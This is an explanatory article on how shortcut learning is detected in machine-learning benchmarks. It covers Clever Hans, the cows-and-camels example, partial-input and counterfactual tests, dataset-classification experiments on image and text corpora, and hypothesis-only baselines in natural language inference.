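# How shortcut learning has been detected in language and vision benchmarks

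## What a shortcut is and how one is detected

Shortcut learning occurs when a model scores well on a test by relying on something other than the ability under test. Machine learning researchers also name this fault after Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic, read words and tell the date at exhibitions in Germany in the early 1900s. Several of their methods for detecting shortcuts closely resemble the ones that exposed the horse.

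Wilhelm von Osten, a mathematics teacher, asked his horse Hans questions, and Hans tapped out the answers with a hoof. A commission found no trickery in 1904, and other people could also question the horse successfully. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found the explanation, which he reported in *Clever Hans* (1907), by varying whether the questioner knew the answer. Hans tapped the right number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner had seen the number card, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody present had seen it. To test sums, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know both. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, and 29 of 31 when the men repeated the trials knowing the totals.

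Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he certainly could not. In 39 of 108 earlier trials with smaller blinders, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge, and he answered 72% of those correctly. Von Osten counted such trials as ones in which Hans saw nothing, which made it look as if Hans needed no visual sign.

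Questioners bent forward slightly to watch Hans's hoof and, without knowing it, signaled him to stop by jerking their heads up a little when the count reached the right number. Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. When he asked for the sum of 3 and 4 but stayed bent until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped 14 times. Hans was skilled at reading very small movements, but at an ordinary exhibition, where the questioner knew the answer and stood in plain view, the audience could not tell that skill from arithmetic.

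### The terms

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with known answers, and a decision rule is the mapping from input to answer that a model has learned. They reach the definition by narrowing down the rules a network might learn for telling drawings of stars from drawings of moons. Most rules fail even on the training drawings. For example, "star if there is a white pixel" is useless because both figures contain white pixels. Other rules fit the training drawings but fail on new drawings of the same kind, which is overfitting. The rules that work on both sets of drawings can still rely on different features. One uses shape, and another counts white pixels, since the moons are smaller.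 A third uses position, because in this set the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons are in the other two corners.

Only the shape rule still works when someone moves or resizes the figures. Geirhos and colleagues call it the intended solution and call the pixel and position rules shortcuts. They trained a small network on such drawings, and it learned the position rule. Its accuracy fell to chance once position no longer matched the category. They add that the training drawings contained no information about which rule people wanted.

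The feature that a shortcut relies on is called the cue, such as position for the network or the head movement for Hans. A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the label (the correct answer recorded with each example) that holds in the dataset but is not part of the task. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues (2024) define this formally in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*. They call a correlation spurious if it links the label to an input feature that is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. A shortcut occurs only when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation.

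Steinmann and colleagues also distinguish two origins of spurious correlations. Some exist in the world before anyone collects data, as water birds spend more time near water. Others arise in sampling, for instance if only the photographs of water birds carried a photographer's signature. The second kind is a form of dataset bias, a systematic difference between a dataset and what it should represent, caused by how people collected or labelled it. An annotation artifact is a pattern that comes from the habits of the people or models that wrote the data. For example, a worker who has to write many sentences that contradict other sentences may habitually add "not", and a model can then use that word to predict the label.

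Researchers disagree about what makes a correlation spurious. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Jiang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the cue as occurring with more than one label, so that it predicts imperfectly. Steinmann and colleagues reject that kind of restriction, because a cue can match the label every time and still be irrelevant to the task. Statisticians call any correlation that is not causal "spurious", but machine-learning researchers seldom do. For *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) read 287 papers and found a causal definition in 12. The most common objection, in 126 papers, was that the correlation fails to hold on new data. In 104 papers, the objection was that it is irrelevant to the task. Both objections depend on what the model is meant to do. If the task were to identify a bird's habitat, the water in the photograph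 would be the relevant feature and the bird would be the cue.

### Cows on grass, camels on sand

A common example, which *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) presented as a thought experiment, is a network that has to tell cows from camels. Suppose someone collects 1,000 photographs of each animal. Of the cows, 95% stand on grass and the rest on sand, and the proportions are reversed for the camels. A network could ignore the animals and follow the rule "grass means cow, sand means camel".

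Developers usually set aside a random part of the data for testing, here 400 photographs. Testing on them is in-distribution, because the test examples were produced in the same way as the training examples. An out-of-distribution test uses examples collected or constructed differently, such as 400 photographs with the usual backgrounds swapped.

| Test set | Cows on grass | Cows on sand | Camels on sand | Camels on grass | Grass rule correct |
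|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 190 | 10 | 190 | 10 | 380 of 400 (95%) |
| Backgrounds swapped | 10 | 190 | 10 | 190 | 20 of 400 (5%) |

Suppose a second network classifies animals by shape and gets 5% of photographs wrong, whatever the background. It also scores 95% on the random split, so that test cannot distinguish the two networks. On the swapped set, the second network still scores 95%, while the first scores 5%. Guessing would give about 50%, so the first network's score means that its predictions very consistently follow something in the photographs that points to the wrong label in this set.

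The swapped set is one of many possible out-of-distribution tests. In another, with the backgrounds evenly mixed, the grass rule would score 50%. Bell and Wang complain that researchers who want correlations to "generalize" rarely say which conditions they mean, although no rule can hold under all of them. Whoever builds the test therefore decides which changes a model should withstand.

Why would a network learn the grass rule, when 5% of its training photographs contradict it? Training lowers the average loss, a measure of error over all the training examples. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the loss on one photograph is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. A network that guesses, at 50% each way, pays 0.69 per photograph. A network that looks only at the background, and puts 95% on the animal that usually goes with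 it, pays 0.05 on the common photographs and 3.00 on the exceptions:

0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 3.00 ≈ 0.20

A rule that uses only the background removes about 70% of the loss. As Jiang and colleagues point out, the standard objective does not take into account which feature reduced the loss. It also averages over all examples, so it obscures that the rule gets every cow on sand wrong. For this reason, some researchers also report accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

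Some pressure to learn shape remains, because most of the leftover loss comes from the exceptions. But only 80 of the 1,600 training photographs are exceptions, and a large network can memorise them one by one, as Steinmann and colleagues describe. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network, also favours simple functions, and a patch of green is simpler than the outline of an animal. According to Geirhos and colleagues, cross-entropy itself encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. Shape may even predict the label less well than the background in this dataset, for example if so many animals are distant or half hidden that shape gives the right answer only 90% of the time. Collecting two million photographs in the same way would keep the same proportion of exceptions, so the background would predict the label just as well.

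### Three claims that need different evidence

Discussions of shortcuts often make three claims together, and each needs its own support: that a cue exists, that a given model uses it, and that its use does harm outside the dataset.

Showing that a cue predicts the label is enough to establish that the cue exists. For the cows and camels, one could count how often each animal appears against each background, or train a network on the backgrounds alone and check that it beats guessing. Neither test involves the model whose ability is in question. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, stress that a model trained on part of the input is a different model from one trained on all of it, so its score describes the dataset. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore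 context, but they don't*, offer a thought experiment in which a person learns a task from examples with the essential material removed, and so has to rely on tell-tale patterns. Given the complete examples, the same person may still learn to do the task properly.

To show that a model uses the cue, a researcher has to separate the cue from the right answer and see which one the model's output follows. Researchers differ on what to assume until that is done. Geirhos and colleagues would not credit a model with a high-level ability if a shortcut could explain its score. They adapt this rule from Morgan's Canon, a maxim in animal psychology against attributing an animal's behaviour to a higher faculty when a lower one explains it. Srikanth and Rudinger warn against dismissing a model's reasoning because its training data contained cues. The two warnings are compatible, because a good score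 on a dataset with a known cue does not establish whether the model has the ability or used the shortcut.

Whether a shortcut does harm depends on where the model is used. Bell and Wang give the example of tides and moonlight, which vary together because the phase of the moon drives both. Neither causes the other, yet a model that predicted tides from the brightness of the night might continue to do fairly well. In the same way, the grass rule would still score 95% on any stream of photographs with the same mix of backgrounds. A failure on the swapped set shows what would happen if the backgrounds changed, but not how often they do. Evidence of harm has to come from the setting in which people will use the model, along with some account of the consequences of its errors there. A shortcut undermines the benchmark even if no one deploys the model, because a high score that a model can reach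 through a cue is poor evidence of the ability being tested.

### Five kinds of test

One way to look for a cue is to hide an essential part of the input and see how often a model still answers correctly. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes this partial-input test, in which researchers reduce every training and test example to the chosen part, train a new model from scratch, and measure its accuracy. A high score shows that the remaining part contains a cue but doesn't identify it. A low score doesn't rule out a cue, because the cue may depend on both parts of the input together. Feng and colleagues built a dataset with one code word in each half of the input, where neither word alone gave any information about the label but the pair determined it. A model that saw one half could do no better than chance, while a model that saw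 both could label every example correctly without understanding anything. On image benchmarks, researchers often skip the retraining and give an already trained model the questions without the pictures, which yields its blind score. This is quicker, but the result is harder to interpret because inputs with a part missing are unlike those in ordinary training, and Elazar and colleagues note that the unusual input may itself affect the answer.

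A challenge set, such as the photographs with swapped backgrounds, tests a model on examples where the cue is misleading. The results are direct evidence of whether the model uses the cue, provided that the new examples differ from the old ones mainly in that cue. If the cows on sand are also smaller and blurrier, those differences could also explain a drop in accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues ask that such tests have a well-defined right answer as well as a clear shift in the data. Testing a network trained on natural photographs with random noise doesn't qualify, because noise has no right answer. The builder also has to suspect a particular cue beforehand.

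Researchers can better test whether a cue causes a prediction by changing only that cue within a single example. They might replace the grass in a photograph of a cow with sand and compare the model's predictions for the two images. Pfungst's deliberate head movements worked on this principle. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), a study of models that judge where an AI agent's run went wrong, applies it by moving one cue in the record of a run while leaving the error in place. Elazar and colleagues reverse the test. They keep the part of the input that may contain the cue and replace the other part with one from a random example, which nearly always changes the correct answer. A model that still gives its old answer is probably ignoring the replaced part. Both versions depend on clean edits. A crudely pasted background adds a new irregularity to the image, and replacement text occasionally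 fits the part that was kept, so the correct answer doesn't change.

Researchers can inspect the model itself with attribution maps, which colour each pixel or word of an input according to how strongly it affected the output. If the map for a photo of a cow highlights the grass but not the cow, the model may be relying on a shortcut. The maps can reveal cues that nobody had thought of, but someone still has to judge whether the highlighted region is legitimate. It is also easier to tell from a map where the influence lies than which feature is responsible, since an animal's outline and the texture of its coat occupy much the same pixels. A deeper problem, raised by Feng and colleagues, is that methods of this kind approximate a complicated model with a simpler one, and the approximation may fail on exactly the inputs where the model behaves strangely.

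The remaining approach measures statistics of the data and needs no trained model. A researcher counts how often each word, answer position or background occurs with each label and looks for imbalances. These are hard to spot by reading examples one at a time, because a sentence containing "not" looks ordinary until someone notices that most such sentences share a label. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) observes that a high partial-input score does not reveal the precise nature of the cue behind it, and counting can identify that cue. However, counting finds only the features that someone chose to count, and researchers disagree about whether every word that occurs more often with one label should be called spurious.

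## Telling image datasets apart

In 2011, researchers in object recognition trained and tested their models on a small number of popular photo collections. The builders of most of these collections wanted a varied sample of the visual world. If they had succeeded, it should have been very hard to tell which collection a photo came from. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) turned guessing a photo's collection into a game called Name That Dataset, and researchers still use versions of it to look for dataset bias.

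"Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" (Torralba and Efros, 2011) trained a linear classifier, a simple model that computes weighted sums of an image's features, to identify which of 12 datasets an image came from, using 1,000 images from each. The best classifier was right on 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising at the largest amount of training data tested. People did well at an easier version of the task, in which they saw three highly recognizable images from each dataset. Most members of the two researchers' labs got more than 75% right, and the winner at a conference that year scored 100%.

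This is partly unsurprising, because the datasets had different purposes. They varied in whether they showed whole scenes or single objects, and in whether they used professional photographs or snapshots. Torralba and Efros therefore cut out only the cars from five datasets and repeated the test. The classifier named the source of 61% of the cars, compared with 20% by guessing. The most recognizable cars showed some of the reasons. Caltech-101 had mostly side views, ImageNet had many racing cars, and small objects often hid part of the cars in LabelMe.

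*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) explains the statistical reasoning behind such tests. If two sets of examples come from the same distribution, a classifier trained to tell them apart should have near-chance accuracy on examples it has not seen, so accuracy clearly above chance is evidence that the distributions differ.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Differences between datasets may not matter for recognizing cars, as long as a model trained on one dataset still works on the others. Torralba and Efros tested this by training a classifier on each of six datasets to pick out images that contain a car, using 500 images with cars and 2,000 without, and testing every classifier on all six. The score was average precision, which is high when a model ranks the images with cars above the rest. A random ranking would score about 5, because 50 of every 1,050 test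 images contained a car.

| Dataset | Trained and tested on it | Trained on it, tested on the others | Trained on the others, tested on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 10.6 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 | 28.5 |
| PASCAL | 35.2 | 32.6 | 22.7 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 | 29.4 |
| Caltech-101 | 96.9 | 26.7 | 39.4 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 | 34.1 |
| Average | 53.4 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

On average, classifiers scored 53.4 on the dataset they were trained on and 27.5 on the other five. The classifier trained on Caltech-101 scored almost perfectly on that dataset and poorly on the others, while the score of the one trained on PASCAL fell very little.

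These drops partly reflect how hard each test set was. A classifier trained to find people in ImageNet scored 20.7 on ImageNet but averaged 33.9 on the other datasets, because the people in Caltech-101 and MSRC were easy to find. It's fairer to compare classifiers on the same test images, as the second and last columns of the table do for cars. In that comparison, the classifier trained on the same dataset it was tested on still beat the average of those trained on other datasets. This held for all six datasets, with margins from 5.5 points on LabelMe to 57.5 on Caltech-101.

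Torralba and Efros also estimated how much the mismatch between datasets reduces the value of training examples. For training a PASCAL car detector, one LabelMe car example was worth 0.26 of a PASCAL example, so an improvement that needed 12,500 more PASCAL examples would need nearly 50,000 from LabelMe. They considered whether weak algorithms were to blame, but argued that no reasonable algorithm could learn from rear views of racing cars that a family sedan seen from the side is also a car.

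They suggested four sources of bias. Selection bias comes from how a dataset's builders find images, for example by searching the web by keyword. Capture bias comes from photographers' habits, such as putting the object in the centre. Nearly all the mugs in a Google image search, for instance, had their handles on the right. Label bias occurs when people name the same thing differently, as with "grass" and "lawn". Negative set bias concerns the images without the object, from which a model learns what does not count as a car or a boat.

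The negative set is the source most directly connected to shortcuts. Nearly every photograph of a boat also shows water, so a classifier can find boats by detecting water unless its training set includes many rivers and lakes without boats. To check whether negative sets were adequate, Torralba and Efros kept each dataset's own cars in the test but drew the images without cars from all six datasets. Average precision for car detection fell from 67.6 to 53.8 on SUN09 and from 56.3 to 47.1 on PASCAL, which suggests that these detectors mistook unfamiliar objects for cars. Precision did not fall on ImageNet, whose negative examples were more varied.

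### The same game with web-scale datasets

Over the next decade, researchers built much larger collections, partly to reduce such biases. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, ran the Name That Dataset test on three of them: YFCC, with 100 million images from the photo-sharing site Flickr; CC, with 12 million captioned images from the web; and DataComp, with about a billion captioned images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They trained a modern neural network on a million images from each, and it correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% expected from guessing.

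The result held for other datasets and networks. Accuracy was at least 62.8% for every trio drawn from a pool of six datasets. A tiny network with 7,000 adjustable parameters still reached 72.4% on the original trio. Liu and He also tested ImageNet against ImageNetV2, whose builders had tried to repeat ImageNet's collection procedure exactly. A network told their images apart with 81.8% accuracy, where chance is 50%.

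People found the game much harder than they had in 2011. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. Some noticed, for instance, that DataComp had many white backgrounds and YFCC had many people, but with such clues they scored only a little above chance.

To check whether memorization could explain the result, Liu and He drew three sets of images at random from YFCC alone and trained a network to tell them apart. It could memorize up to 10,000 training images per set, but scored about 33% on new images, the rate expected from guessing. To check whether the original network relied on traces too subtle for people to see, such as those left by JPEG compression, they retrained it on degraded images. Accuracy stayed at 75% or more after they added noise or blur, and at 78.4% when they reduced the images to 64 ×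 64 pixels. They inferred that the network used more than low-level traces.

As further evidence, the researchers froze a network that had learned only to name datasets and trained a single new layer on top to recognize ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Its accuracy was 27.7%, compared with 6.7% for a network with random weights and 76.7% for one trained by a method designed to learn useful visual features. The network had evidently learned something about the content of photographs from naming datasets, though not much.

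### Which differences carry the signal

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) ran partial-input tests to find out what the networks were using. They transformed the images from YFCC, CC and DataComp so that each version kept only one kind of information, and trained a new model on each version. Their network scored 82.0% on the untouched images, slightly below Liu and He's, because they trained it for less time.

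| What remained of each image | Accuracy (chance 33.3%) |
|---|---|
| The original image | 82.0% |
| Fine detail only | 79.2% |
| A copy that an autoencoder compressed and rebuilt | 77.4% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each pixel from the camera | 73.1% |
| Coarse structure only | 70.4% |
| A map showing the kind of object at each pixel | 69.8% |
| A paragraph describing the image | 66.1% |
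| A sentence describing the image | 63.8% |
| A new image generated from that sentence | 58.1% |
| The same pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| The average colour | 48.5% |

Almost every feature of an image gave some indication of its source. Even the average colour helped, because YFCC photographs are darker. Overall layout mattered surprisingly little, since cutting the images into 16 × 16 pixel squares and shuffling the squares barely reduced accuracy. The percentages can't be added up or treated as shares of a total, because the different versions of the images contain much of the same information. Outlines, for example, reveal a lot about which objects are present.

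The caption rows are the most informative. A vision-language model wrote the captions, and a separate text model identified the dataset from the words alone, which means that the datasets differ in what they depict. Zeng and colleagues report that YFCC has more outdoor scenes and groups of people, DataComp has more products and graphics on plain backgrounds, and CC has some of both. They connect these differences to how the builders collected the images. YFCC's images come from Flickr, where users upload personal photographs, whereas DataComp's builders kept only images that resembled ImageNet's and closely matched their captions, which favours single objects and pictures containing text.

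### The objection from image size

In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue that networks identify these datasets largely from traces of the images' original size. YFCC, CC and DataComp contain images of noticeably different dimensions. Liu and He had resized all images to a standard size before testing, and concluded that the network could not use the original dimensions directly. But resizing affects an image differently depending on its original size. Enlarging a 100-pixel image adds new pixels between the old ones, which makes it smooth, while a 2,000-pixel image stays crisp when shrunk. Saleknia and Sabokrou contend that the noise and blur in the earlier experiments left this difference largely intact.

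Three networks of different designs, trained to tell the datasets apart, scored 84% to 87% on the usual images. When given 1,000 computer-generated textures with no recognizable content, each 100 × 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, they assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. With textures of 640 × 640 pixels, a size more typical of CC, they assigned 49% to 57% to CC. The networks had learned to respond to traces of image size, more strongly for small images than for large ones. The textures offered no other cues, so the experiment doesn't show how much these traces matter in images with recognizable content.

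In a more direct test, Saleknia and Sabokrou shrank every image to 112 × 112 pixels and then enlarged it to the usual 224 × 224, so that all images went through the same final enlargement. Accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%, which is still more than twice the chance level. It is hard to tell how much of the accuracy had depended on the images' original size, because some traces of that size probably survived, as they acknowledge, and shrinking an image to a quarter of its pixels also destroys real detail, such as small print. Liu and He had lost only about 6 percentage points when they reduced images to 64 × 64, though they had 100 times as many training images.

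Saleknia and Sabokrou also tried to isolate the traces. They resized each image to 224 × 224 and back to its original dimensions, then subtracted one version from the other to get a "residual" image of what the resizing had changed. Networks trained only on residuals scored 88% to 89%, higher than networks trained on the photographs.

This result is weaker than it looks. Shrinking an image removes fine detail, much of it along the edges of objects, so a residual resembles a faint line drawing of the scene. Zeng and colleagues had already obtained 73% from outlines and 79% from fine detail. The procedure may also exaggerate the effect of size, because an image that was already small loses hardly anything and should leave an almost blank residual.

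Finally, Saleknia and Sabokrou proposed a way to measure differences in content without training a classifier on dataset names. They used DINOv2, a vision model trained on 142 million unlabelled images to produce similar outputs for different crops and colourings of the same picture. They reduced its output to 20 numbers per image, then used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the images into three groups without using the dataset names. When they matched the groups to the datasets as favourably as possible, 46.95% of the images were in the right group. They call this close to chance and conclude that earlier work greatly overstated the differences in content. The same procedure had recovered the categories of CIFAR-10, a standard set of object photographs, with 82% accuracy, so it can find groups when they are distinct.

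Clustering finds the most prominent grouping, which may not be the one of interest. Suppose two datasets each contain equal numbers of dogs and cars, but one was photographed entirely indoors and the other entirely outdoors. An algorithm asked to form two groups may well separate the dogs from the cars. It would then score 50% at telling the datasets apart, the same as guessing, even though the setting of each photograph shows which dataset it came from. *Measuring the Validity of Clustering Validation Datasets*, by Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues, raises the general problem that a dataset's labels may not match its clusters.

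The DINOv2 output contained more information than the clustering found. A linear classifier trained on the same output, with the dataset names as labels, scored 66.91%. Saleknia and Sabokrou attribute such gaps to leftover traces of image size. To support this, they compared DataComp images with copies enlarged by an AI upscaling program. The linear classifier told originals from copies 76.61% of the time, while clustering scored 50.01%, which is chance. So DINOv2 retains traces of processing, much as other vision models retain traces of cameras and compression. But the comparison also shows that clustering can completely miss a difference that a simple classifier detects in the same data.

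Traces of size also can't easily explain the results with captions. Captions contain no pixels, and the images that Zeng and colleagues generated from them all came from one program, whatever the size of the originals. A blurry original might occasionally have produced a vaguer caption, but that seems unlikely to raise accuracy from 33% to 64%. Since captions also leave out most of what a picture shows, the differences in content are probably larger than the caption scores suggest. Saleknia and Sabokrou themselves found recognizable themes among the correctly clustered images, with people and indoor scenes in CC, products in DataComp and outdoor views in YFCC. The remaining dispute is over how much of the 85% comes from content and how much from size, which none of these experiments can cleanly separate.

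### What a dataset classifier can and cannot show

A score above chance on new images shows that two datasets differ, but it is a poor measure of how much. Suppose two datasets of beaches and kitchens differ only in their mix, with 60% beaches in the first and 40% in the second. The best possible classifier would assign every beach to the first dataset and every kitchen to the second, and would be right only 60% of the time. If the datasets had identical contents except for a faint mark in the corner of every image in one of them, a classifier could reach 100%. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) notes this limitation for datasets that mix the same sources in different proportions.

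Mansour and Heckel applied the test to text. C4 and FineWeb are two large collections of web pages for training language models, filtered from Common Crawl in similar ways. A small language model told passages from the two apart 87.4% of the time, while two researchers did so 63% of the time. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and other formatting, the model's accuracy dropped to 72.4%, so formatting was part of the signal, as image size seems to be for photographs. For chest X-rays, *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) attributes the signal mainly to pixel intensity and texture, and hardly at all to anatomy.

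A high score at telling datasets apart also does not predict whether a model trained on one dataset will fail on another. In *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues, 2015), a classifier using features from a neural network almost never confused two of the datasets, ETH80 and MSRCORID. Yet the differences between them hardly affected a car classifier trained on ETH80, which had an average precision of 100 on ETH80 and 93.5 on MSRCORID. For cows, the score fell from 91.9 to 4.1.

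*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) likewise treats detecting a change in the data and deciding whether it is harmful as separate problems. The second usually requires training a model for the task and testing it on the other dataset. Mansour and Heckel did this for text, using perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a passage. A model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 46.1 on RefinedWeb, another Common Crawl collection, compared with 35.1 for a model trained on RefinedWeb itself. A model trained on the same total amount of text, drawn from seven datasets, came close at 37.4. Liu and He found a similar pattern with images. Models did best on the dataset they had trained on, but a model trained on an equal mixture did best on average.

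But mixing datasets can also create a shortcut. If the cows came from YFCC and the camels from DataComp, a network could label most of the photographs correctly by recognizing the dataset, and a random test split would not reveal this. Traces of an image's source don't help a network tell cows from camels as long as both animals come from the same sources in the same proportions.

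## Judging entailment from one of two sentences

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. Taking the premise as true, it labels the pair as entailment if the hypothesis must also be true, contradiction if the hypothesis can't be true, and neutral if the premise leaves the matter open. Researchers have used the task to test language understanding because a correct answer seems to depend on what both sentences mean. In 2018, three groups independently found that a model could often choose the right label after reading only the hypothesis.

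### How workers wrote the sentences

Much of the evidence concerns the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015). The first sentence of each pair, the premise, was a caption that someone had written for a Flickr photograph. About 2,500 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers saw captions without the photographs and wrote three new sentences for each caption, one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. This produced 570,152 sentence pairs, with nearly equal numbers of the three kinds.

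For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions to workers included the example sentences "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (possibly true) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false).

Bowman and colleagues asked four workers besides the original writer to label each of about 57,000 pairs. At least three of the five people agreed on 98% of the pairs, and all five agreed on 58%. The labels were therefore mostly sound, but checking pairs one at a time can't reveal annotation artifacts.

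SNLI describes only visible scenes, in short and simple sentences. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI to cover a wider range of English. It has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten genres that include fiction, government documents and telephone conversations. Another 387 workers wrote the hypotheses in much the same way as for SNLI. The training data and the "matched" test set use five of the genres, and the "mismatched" test set uses the other five.

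### Reading only the hypothesis

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, ran a partial-input test on SNLI and MultiNLI by training fastText on the hypotheses alone. FastText is a simple text classifier that uses the words and two-word sequences in a sentence but otherwise ignores word order. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% on the matched set and 52.3% on the mismatched set, while always choosing the most common label would score about 35% on either set.

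To find the cues, they computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each word and each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a word and a label is calculated by dividing the share of hypotheses that have both by the share expected if the two were unrelated, then taking the logarithm. If they are unrelated, the PMI is zero. With three equally common labels, a word that occurs only in contradictions has a PMI of log 3, or about 1.1. Rare words can reach this value by chance, so Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every word-label count. A word found in ten hypotheses, all contradictions, is then treated as if only 35% of its uses were contradictions. For a word found in 10,000 contradictions and nowhere else, the figure is 98%.

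The high-scoring words suggest how the workers wrote their hypotheses. For entailment, they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For neutral hypotheses, they added plausible details the premise didn't mention, using words like "tall", "sad" and "favorite", or gave a reason or purpose. For contradictions, they wrote "nobody" or "no", or said that someone was sleeping, which is incompatible with almost any activity. "Cat" also indicated contradiction, probably because many of the photographs showed dogs.

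Each of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in SNLI appears in at most 3.2% of contradictions, so the classifier's 67% accuracy must come from many weak cues. Length was another cue. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more tokens (words and punctuation marks) were neutral, while about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. Some workers seem to have produced entailments by deleting words from the premise.

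Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the example in the instructions primed the workers, since it contains "animals", "outdoors" and a purpose ("to catch a stick"). They infer this from the resemblance and did not test other instructions. MultiNLI allows a rough comparison because its workers saw different examples. Its top words for entailment were "some", "yes", "something", "sometimes" and "various", and negation still indicated contradiction. The example may therefore have influenced particular words, while the workers' tendency to write vaguely and to negate probably comes from the task itself.

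### The same test on ten datasets

In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues trained a neural network on only the hypotheses from ten datasets. Workers had written the hypotheses for two of the datasets. For five others, people had labelled pairs mostly assembled by software. The remaining three were converted automatically from datasets for other language tasks.

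| Dataset | Origin of the pairs | Hypothesis only | Most common label | Best published result with both sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Written by workers | 69.0% | 34.3% | 89.3% |
| MultiNLI (matched) | Written by workers | 55.5% | 35.5% | 80.6% |
| SPR | Converted | 86.6% | 65.4% | 80.6% |
| SciTail | Labelled by people | 66.6% | 60.0% | 77.3% |
| JOCI | Labelled by people | 62.6% | 57.3% | none given |
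| FN+ | Converted | 61.1% | 57.5% | 80.5% |
| ADD-1 | Labelled by people | 85.3% | 85.3% | 92.2% |
| SICK | Labelled by people | 56.9% | 56.9% | 84.6% |
| DPR | Converted | 50.0% | 50.0% | 49.5% |
| MPE | Labelled by people | 42.4% | 42.4% | 56.3% |

On six datasets, the hypothesis-only network did better than always guessing the most common label, with the largest relative gains on the two written by crowd workers. On SPR it also beat the best published model that read both sentences. SPR asks about the participants in an event, with hypotheses such as "The judge was aware of the dismissing". A reader could guess that this is true without seeing the other sentence, because judges usually know what they are doing. Poliak and colleagues accept that such world knowledge may be a legitimate part of understanding language, whereas knowing that "sleeping" tends to go with one label is not. The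 hypothesis-only score doesn't show which kind of knowledge the network used.

The failures also need careful interpretation. In DPR, the hypothesis repeats the premise with a pronoun filled in, as in "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient". A reader could judge that sentence without seeing the premise, so DPR should have been unusually easy for a network given only the hypothesis. The network scored 50%, but so did the best published model given both sentences. The network probably failed because models of the time couldn't do the task at all, so its score is little evidence about whether DPR contains cues.

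### Easy and Hard examples

To test whether models that read both sentences scored well because of these cues, Gururangan and colleagues divided each test set in two. They labeled the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right Easy and the rest Hard. They then trained three of the strongest models of the day on the full data and scored them on each part.

| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, Easy | SNLI, Hard | MultiNLI matched, all | MultiNLI matched, Easy | MultiNLI matched, Hard |
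|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAM | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts and that the field had overestimated its progress. DIIN's drop of about 21 points on SNLI supports this conclusion. But DIIN still scored 72.7% on the Hard examples, where the classifier that defined the split would score 0% by construction, so DIIN was clearly using the premise much of the time. Hard examples may also be difficult for reasons unrelated to cues. For instance, a mislabelled pair is more likely to be among them because its label doesn't fit the wording.

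In *HypoNLI*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) built a stricter split. They searched the training hypotheses for short word patterns that were strongly associated with one label. For example, 85.2% of SNLI hypotheses containing "video games" were contradictions. They counted an example as hard only if every such pattern in its hypothesis was associated with a wrong label. In one hard example, the hypothesis describes a gentleman "with no chest hair" who "wrangles his way through a toilet seat". The word "no" is associated with contradiction and "his way" with neutral, but the correct label is entailment because the premise describes a bare-chested man doing the same thing.

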